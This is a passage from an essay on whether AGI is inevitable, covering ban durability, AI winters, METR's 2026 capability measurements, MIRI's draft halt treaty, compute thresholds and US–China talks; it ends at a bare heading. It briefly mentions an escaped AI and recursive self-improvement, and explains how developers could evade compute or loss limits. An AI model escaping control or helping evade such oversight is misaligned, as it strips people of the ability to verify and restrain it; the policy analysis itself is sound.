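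A ban on AGI can last for ever only if its yearly chance of failing falls over time. If that chance stays fixed above zero, every ban eventually fails, and barriers "only delay the inevitable". But if the chance began at 2 per cent and halved every ten years, as it might if the norm against building AGI grew stronger, the ban would have about a two in three chance of lasting for ever. Barnett and colleagues haven't shown that the chance won't shrink like this, which they need to do to establish that AGI is inevitable.

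Delay has value even if prevention eventually fails. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2024), defenders of the nuclear treaty say that the rate at which the bomb spreads matters as much as the number of countries that have it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI, and even a ban with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year would probably last that long. ControlAI wants 20 years, which would require a much more reliable ban. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a 50-year ban would give everyone decades more life, but it would only postpone the catastrophe if nobody learned to control a superintelligence in that time. Maas therefore thinks permanent restraint makes most sense for people who believe that safe alignment is extremely unlikely. The Mechanize founders expect AGI to cure diseases and lengthen lives, so in their view people would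 die unnecessarily during every year of a successful ban.

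## AI winters and abandoned AI programmes

Even without a ban, AGI might not arrive if research stalled or investors lost interest, both of which have happened to AI before. In an AI winter, funding and interest collapse after AI fails to meet expectations. Historians agree that one began in the late 1980s, and some people who doubt that AGI is coming soon expect another winter.

### The case for a plateau

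Theodore Modis's argument against Kurzweil rests on the S-curve. In its simplest version, growth slows as the technology approaches its ceiling:

growth rate = k × (1 − x / L)

Here x is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. A technology at 1 per cent of its ceiling still grows at 99 per cent of its initial rate, so nobody could distinguish its growth from endless exponential growth. At half the ceiling it grows at half the initial rate, and the slowdown is obvious.

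According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. For AGI, the height of the plateau matters more than its timing. A plateau prevents AGI only if it lies below human ability, and Modis's general argument gives no reason to think it does.

Economists have offered more specific reasons for doubt. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a field must double its research every 13 years to keep progressing at the same rate. AI companies might use AI to do the extra research. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that models trained on human behaviour wouldn't perform better than humans. AI's performance in mathematics has since been evidence against his argument, because a model that can check its own proofs doesn't have to imitate anyone.

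Sceptics also point to the field's record of bad forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every job in an organisation. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes him in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), but notes that predictions about computer graphics and databases were also too optimistic and eventually came true. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but weaker evidence that a goal is out of reach.

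### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is a "normal" technology doesn't require AI to stall, though people often count them among those who expect it to. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they classed even the internet as "normal". After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people later that year, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that anyone who had accepted their thesis because of that disappointment might not have understood it.

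Their claim is mainly about how quickly AI changes the world outside the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is some future discontinuity, such as from recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

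By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing advanced AI as transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society, and wrote that the speed of human and organisational change would limit those effects more than the speed of technical progress. They use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

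Narayanan and Kapoor's view concerns the effects of superintelligence, not whether anyone will build it, so they could be right about slow adoption in hospitals and law firms even if AGI arrived next year. Slow adoption could still affect whether companies build AGI. If customers take ten years to reorganise their work around AI, the revenue may come too late for investors who paid for the data centres, and funding could collapse while the models are still improving. Something similar happened to expert systems in the 1980s, though they also had much more severe technical limits.

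### Translation, perceptrons and the Lighthill report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Its promoters expected practical machine translation within about five years. The US government spent roughly $20 million on the research because it wanted to read Soviet science. In 1966 a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported that human translators were faster, more accurate and cheaper, and saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. American funding then largely ended, mostly because the technology had failed to do what its sponsors were paying for and little because of politics or fashion.

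The decline of neural networks is a harder case. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist funded by the US Navy, built the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results, and output "yes" if the total exceeded a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a machine with a single layer of such weights had severe limits.

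The simplest limit is that a perceptron can't output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. It must output no when both are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must output yes for either input alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the perceptron outputs yes when both inputs are on.

A second layer removes this problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron to several layers would be "sterile". Money and students went to symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote out rules and facts by hand.

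Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants, argued in 1996 that the usual story, in which a mathematical proof ended neural network research, was the winning side's version of events. Rosenblatt and others already knew that single-layer machines were limited, and several groups had given up on multilayer ones after failing to train them. The proof did not settle whether multilayer machines could be trained. In Olazaran's account, the controversy closed because the symbolic researchers, who were establishing themselves as the leaders of AI, treated a result about one kind of network as a verdict on the whole approach. Pinch and Bijker found the same kind of closure in the history of the bicycle. Olazaran's account of how people interpreted the proof is persuasive, but the training problem was real, and no solution became widely known until the 1980s.

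Politics mattered most in Britain. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the Science Research Council that attacked the idea of a general science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI laboratory in the country. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but objected to the ambitious work that claimed to unite the two.

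Many histories say the report set off an international AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks that winter never happened. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or one in eleven members of its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery. American military funding did become stricter, but largely because Congress worried during the Vietnam War era that the armed forces had too much influence over universities. The cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote memoirs of the period.

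### The boom of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen (some $400 million) on it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in making televisions, unless Washington invested heavily in expert systems, which were programs that used hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists.

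The warning worked. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent more than $1 billion over ten years. One of its showpieces was a self-driving military vehicle. Britain started its own programme, Alvey, worth about £350 million. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the vehicles failed to roll, Japan gave up, the start-ups went bust, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's other column in Communications of the ACM, recounts that this was happening by the end of the decade, much as he had described.

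The programmes ended for different reasons. The Fifth Generation project ran for its full term, and its engineers built working parallel computers, but few customers wanted machines designed for logic programming because ordinary computers were improving fast. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987. The technology had disappointed, the Reagan administration was cutting budgets, and the agency's leaders had become more interested in high-performance numerical computing. It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most.

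Expert systems worked in at least a few places. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers, began with 480 rules. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Most companies couldn't afford that many staff. They had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but had to hire even scarcer specialists to maintain it.

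The market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run the main programming language of AI, began to collapse in 1987, partly because progress in computing had enabled standard workstations to run Lisp nearly as well for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics, its larger rival, followed in 1993.

Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out in the 1980s to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading, a job he thought would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc survived the AI winter, passed to a private company and grew to 30 million rules. But it never achieved what Lenat had hoped, despite funding that Haigh puts at more than $500 million.

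### Whether money and belief decide the course of AI

People who deny that AGI is inevitable can build an argument on this history:

1. AI research needs sponsors.
2. Sponsors have withdrawn before, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with results.
3. When they did, the work slowed or changed direction.
4. So the course of AI depends on what people choose to fund and believe in, and they could choose differently now.

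According to Haigh, AI was so vulnerable because a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little that anyone wanted to buy. The leading companies are still few, and their computers are vastly more expensive, but they now have paying customers, which makes AI much less dependent on government goodwill. A loss of faith among investors could still do great damage, because the companies are spending in expectation of much larger revenues.

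Those who think AGI is inevitable reply that the winters only delayed it. Computers kept improving while AI was out of favour. Intel's main processor had 275,000 transistors in 1985 and 42 million in 2000. Research also continued in other countries and under other names. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that neural network researchers called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published a forerunner of today's image-recognition networks in 1980.

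Some of what the sponsors abandoned came back, and some did not:

| Abandoned work | Support fell away | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1966 | IBM revived it around 1990, using statistics instead of grammar rules |
| Neural networks | About 1969 | Revived in the 1980s, and now the basis of most AI |
| Self-driving vehicles | 1987 | Robotaxis now carry paying passengers |
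| Lisp machines | 1987 | No return |
| Expert systems | About 1990 | No comparable boom |
| Fifth Generation logic computers | 1992 | No return |

Researchers returned to widely shared goals, such as translating languages and driving cars, even when they did not revive the original methods. This is fairly good evidence that a valuable goal can survive the failure of a programme. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, the field that ALPAC's report had nearly ended in America.

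Nobody can say how long the AI winters delayed progress. More money for neural networks in 1975 might have produced better training methods sooner, but Hooker's hardware lottery argument suggests that researchers would still have had to wait for faster chips. Lost funding could therefore have delayed the field by a few years or a few decades.

The reply also has little bearing on a ban. In a winter, sponsors lose interest, but researchers who still believe in the work can continue with whatever money they have. Fukushima, for example, could do his research openly. A government ban on advanced AI would be meant to stop such researchers too, and the AI winters don't show whether that is possible.

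### METR's measurements in 2026

AI still appears to be improving rapidly in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model can complete it half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked.

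Modis's formula gives a rough idea of how far away a ceiling would have to be. If models were halfway there, their growth rate would have halved and the doubling time would have doubled. Yet according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon was doubling every four months on METR's original plot, so the pace has if anything increased. If growth has lost no more than a fifth of its original speed, the ceiling would be at least five times the present level, or about 135 hours, which is more than three weeks of full-time work. This assumes a smooth S-curve, but progress could stop more abruptly if funding ran out.

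The sceptics have better evidence on work that is hard to score. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues find that they are improving on hard-to-score tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, but notes that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model by trial and error.

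Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This is a serious objection to treating METR's figures as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary office. But OpenAI's horizon still grew over those four months, and a model can perform far below what its benchmark scores suggest without being close to a limit.

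The other reason to doubt a plateau is that AI now helps to build AI. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

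In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought. The doubling of speed also rules out the strongest version of the view that a shortage of compute would cancel the benefit of more AI researchers. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and he considers a runaway intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

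### Whether a pause would become a winter

wolajacy, the LessWrong writer who fears that a pause would probably end the chance of superintelligence, thinks that only two fundamental forces drive AI forward. They are Moore's law, the long-run improvement of computer chips, and the growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, so it "probably equals an AI winter", with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

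The claim about investment has good support. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the compute used to train leading models had doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every 6 months after that. Most of the speed-up came from higher spending. Twenty doublings take ten years at the faster rate and about 33 years at the older one.

People could still build superintelligence after an AI winter. If the price of computing kept halving about every two and a half years, as it has historically, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in 25 years and would no longer need an investment boom. wolajacy also leaves out better algorithms. Both kinds of progress could slow in a winter, because AI companies now pay for much of the development of new chips and for research on algorithms. Even so, AI recovered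 from the last winter, which lasted about two decades.

A pause would also differ from a winter in its cause. Investors abandoned expert systems because the products disappointed customers. During a pause, companies could keep selling models that people already find useful, and investors would know that better ones were possible. Investors might demand a higher return in case governments intervened again, and some companies would struggle to pay for data centres they couldn't fully use. But investors would still have a reason to fund AI when the pause ended.

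In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once stopped, would never restart. She compares it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear that investors would permanently lose interest, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry that an international ban could outlast the reasons for it.

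## Whether AGI development could be stopped now

Whether governments could impose a pause on AGI development now depends on how many developers can build the most advanced models, what they need to build them, whether outsiders would notice the work, and whether rivals would agree to stop. A pause wouldn't necessarily end investment in AI.

### Chips and data centres

Probably no more than about a dozen companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can train a model close to the frontier. They need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few firms can supply. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines for printing their finest details. Governments could use this supply chain to decide who gets new chips. Aguirre would also build limits into the chips themselves,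 much like the security features in a phone.

The data centres are also hard to hide. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are running an existing model for customers or training a more powerful one. Inspectors would need to enter the building or see reliable records to find out.

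Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest is used to serve cloud customers or to recommend videos and advertisements. A government that stopped only those five developers would leave most of the world's AI chips available for others to rent. The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

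### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from four researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would limit the number of arithmetical operations that anyone could use to train a model:

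| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The ban would cover models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

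To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find existing chips by combining sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. It would also track every new chip from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored building.

An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a cluster of 16, the largest the limit would allow, would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone secretly using one such cluster could therefore easily exceed the lower threshold, but not the upper one.

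The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is unavoidable, because better algorithms would eventually make the limits on chips useless. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to interview. If a country refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt its project by other means. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems.

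Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist, so they suggest smaller steps that could lead up to it.

Scher and colleagues also warned that a halt had to come before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. In November 2026 METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, so a treaty signed today would probably need much more intrusive rules than the ones Scher and colleagues drafted.

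### How quickly a compute limit loses its grip

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can train an equally capable model with fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues assumed that the number needed falls threefold a year. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. At that rate, a model that needs *C* operations today will need this many in *t* years:

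C / 6ᵗ

If training today's best models takes 10²⁶ operations, that requirement would have to fall a hundredfold before someone could train an equally good model within MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴. Some capable models may already need only 10²⁵.

| Operations needed today | Fits under 10²⁴ at threefold a year | Fits under 10²⁴ at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | After 4.2 years | After 2.6 years |
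| 10²⁵ | After 2.1 years | After 1.3 years |

At sixfold a year, a fixed limit on computing power would no longer block models as capable as today's best well before the end of the decade. It would block superintelligence for longer if superintelligence needs far more computing power than today's models, but nobody knows whether it does.

Legal thresholds based on training compute may miss some frontier models. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model in their AI safety laws. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks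 a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

The news alarmed people who want a treaty. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶. He is right, and even 10²⁶ is a hundred times MIRI's limit. But a third commenter also seems right that secret projects would be easier than treaty designers had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

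The cost of using AI is falling even faster than the cost of training it. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of achieving a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. A dangerous ability can therefore quickly become cheap to use once somebody has built it, though this figure doesn't measure how fast a limit on training becomes less effective.

The hacking ability of the best closed models may also become free to download. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its internal numbers, so anyone with suitable chips can run it and nobody can recall it. A halt might stop the next model, but people could still use the existing ones.

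### Limits on research

The sixfold rate comes from a period in which companies were spending heavily on research, and they might not be able to keep it up under a treaty. Finding better algorithms takes chips as well as ideas, because researchers have to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

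(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a treaty cut research compute to a tenth and left research labour unchanged, progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its old speed, and the yearly gain would fall from sixfold to a little under twofold. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then stay above MIRI's limit for about seven years instead of 2.6, or for about 20 years if the treaty cut research compute to a hundredth. Nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range, and AI could greatly increase the supply of research labour. But the calculation suggests that a ban would work for much longer if it restricted experiments as well as big training runs.

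Small, hidden projects might also gain less than the sixfold rate implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques barely help small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. A hidden project with a few dozen chips would gain little from them.

Governments could restrict research compute without banning it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log every job its chips run and publish the share of computing time spent on making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while serving customers takes up 51 per cent. By Tadepalli's formula, this would slow software progress by about two-fifths. Dean and Larsen concede that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version of their scheme, but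 they think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown, but not to prove that research had stopped completely.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to push pretraining loss below certain levels until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike a limit on compute, this limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved.

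Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would ignore reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

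Pre-training perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would do some good as part of a larger package.

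### Whether China would stop

Even perfect verification would be useless if one of the two leading countries refused to take part. Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks China would refuse, and he wouldn't risk a halt because "if they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," Axios reported.

Chinese officials have said they want to talk with the United States about AI, but they haven't offered to stop developing it. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. Guo said they needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A government preparing to halt AI development would probably not have put development first. A commentary from Tsinghua University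 notes that China has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks.

Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US and China would hold talks on AI in September, the first official ones under Trump. Bessent was due to lead the American side. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the new talks to a modest exchange of technical advice and not attempting an arms-control deal. Such an exchange would be easier to achieve, but it wouldn't show whether China would accept a halt.

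Neither the Chinese nor the American government is well prepared to negotiate a ban on dangerous AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and that several American agencies are competing for the role. Somebody in each country would have to define which models are dangerous before the two could agree to ban them.

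China's chip policy is some evidence for Bessent's view. According to a Fudan University account of the May summit, Trump said China had chosen not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". A country that wants its own chip industry presumably intends to keep building AI. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will lose much of their control over the chip supply, and a treaty will depend more on Beijing's willingness to count its own chips.

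However, Bessent's fear of a rival getting ahead applies at least as strongly to China, which is behind. If the Chinese government believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence, it might prefer a halt to a race it expected to lose, provided that inspections could confirm the Americans had really stopped. Xi Jinping and President Biden set a small precedent in 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

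The United States could also pause alone until its lead ran out, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to restrain China, and supports three bills in Congress on chip controls.

### What governments and companies agreed to in 2026

During a state visit by Xi in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, and would give officials some practice in sharing bad news.

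On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors what its models can do, a second internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

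Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

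| Agreement or appeal | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|
| US–China hotline | A channel for reporting incidents, with no limit on development |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits at six companies |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits |
| UN appeal | Nothing yet |

None of these requires anyone to slow AI development. They could still be useful first steps, since the staged version of MIRI's treaty also begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. But the accord includes only American companies, and neither superpower has signed the Paris Call, so only the hotline connects the two countries that matter most.

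### Stopping alone and stopping together

The claim that no company or country can stop AGI by abstaining has good support. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, and Scher and colleagues think that even the United States and China together could delay AGI by only a couple of years if they didn't enforce the halt elsewhere. A developer can slow its own work. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. Its rivals could use that time to catch up.

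The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that everyone acting together couldn't stop AGI development. Frontier training still needs thousands of scarce chips in buildings that satellites can see, and a joint halt with inspections would remove much of the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. Such a halt would probably be technically feasible for several years, and for longer if it also restricted research. Sustaining it for decades would be much harder, since inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters of chips.

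Whether the governments would agree is much less certain. Bessent may be right about China, but the talks and agreements of 2026 haven't tested his prediction, because none included an offer to stop if China stopped too. A government that wants to make that offer has a reason to do so soon. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, then after a 16-month delay a cheat could train the same model with about a tenth as much.

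## Whether belief in inevitability helps to bring AGI about

When Bessent says that China won't pause, he gives American companies a reason to keep going, and their progress gives China a reason to do the same. His forecast could come true partly because people act on it. In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, called this kind of forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the belief that AGI is inevitable might be one too.

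### How a forecast can help to make itself true

The process would work like this:

1. People whom others trust forecast that AGI is coming.
2. Investors put money into it, and talented researchers choose to work on it.
3. Rivals who have doubts join in, because they don't want to be late if the forecast is right.
4. The extra money and talent produce progress.
5. People take the progress as proof of the forecast, and invest more.

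Sociologists described this pattern in other technologies long before the AI boom. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, argued in 1993 that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Once sponsors accept the promise, the researchers who made it have to deliver, and companies that ignore the field have to explain why. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues added that shared expectations help engineers, suppliers and funders coordinate, because each can guess what the others will do.

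Suppose that only two companies can build AGI, and that each would do so only if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to. If each puts that chance at 80 per cent, both build it, but if each puts it at 20 per cent, neither does. In both cases, the companies thought the actual outcome was the more likely one, so the outcome can't show that AGI was bound to arrive. But if a third company could build AGI and wanted it for the money, it would do so even if the first two didn't expect each other to.

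### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The industry roughly kept to that pace for decades, and people who expect AGI have often treated Moore's law as a model for technology in general. Fisher and Severini cite a 2021 essay in which Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and a future that was "unstoppable".

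The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies used it to decide what to build. They expected rivals to beat them if they aimed lower than Moore's law predicted, and they risked designing a chip that nobody could make if they aimed much higher. From the early 1990s, the American industry published a roadmap, which later became international, with dates by which each material and machine had to be ready. The roadmap marked targets in red if nobody yet knew how to meet them. A supplier could then spend years developing a machine, confident that customers would want it.

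Planning only partly explains why Moore's law held. Smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, so companies had good reasons to shrink them. The industry expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising too, and Intel talked of reaching 10 gigahertz, but in 2004 it cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz chip because processors were getting too hot to run much faster. A shared forecast can keep an industry on schedule only while its targets are physically possible. Moore's law is also poor proof that technology advances by itself, since thousands of people were working to a published timetable.

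### Whether belief moved money into AI

Investors believe in most technologies that succeed, so their belief alone doesn't show that it contributed to the success. Better evidence would be investments made before results justified them, or statements from the time in which people gave the forecast as their reason for acting. The best evidence would be a comparison of people who had seen the same results but held different beliefs and acted differently.

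The expert systems boom of the 1980s meets the first two tests. Governments spent heavily after Feigenbaum warned that Japan would pull ahead, but the products still disappointed most customers. Evidently, belief in a technology can help it get funding without making it work.

OpenAI's founding meets the same two tests. Altman proposed the company partly because he thought nobody could stop AI, and he did so years before it had a product. OpenAI has probably sped up the development of AGI, and if so, his belief contributed to that.

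Later spending is harder to interpret. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. His reasoning almost exactly matches the third step, in which rivals spend to avoid being late. But ChatGPT already had a huge number of users by then, and Pichai added that Google could use the data centres for other things. A company with no opinion about AGI might have built many of the data centres anyway.

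An investor doesn't need to think AGI is inevitable, only that it is feasible and will make money. Belief in inevitability matters more for people who would otherwise hold back, such as developers who fear AGI and politicians who could restrict it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) provides some evidence about politicians. It analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study concludes that belief in inevitability led him to dismiss laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. That goes too far, because although Blumenthal had given up on a pause, in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley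 proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence.

### How people judge outcomes they expect

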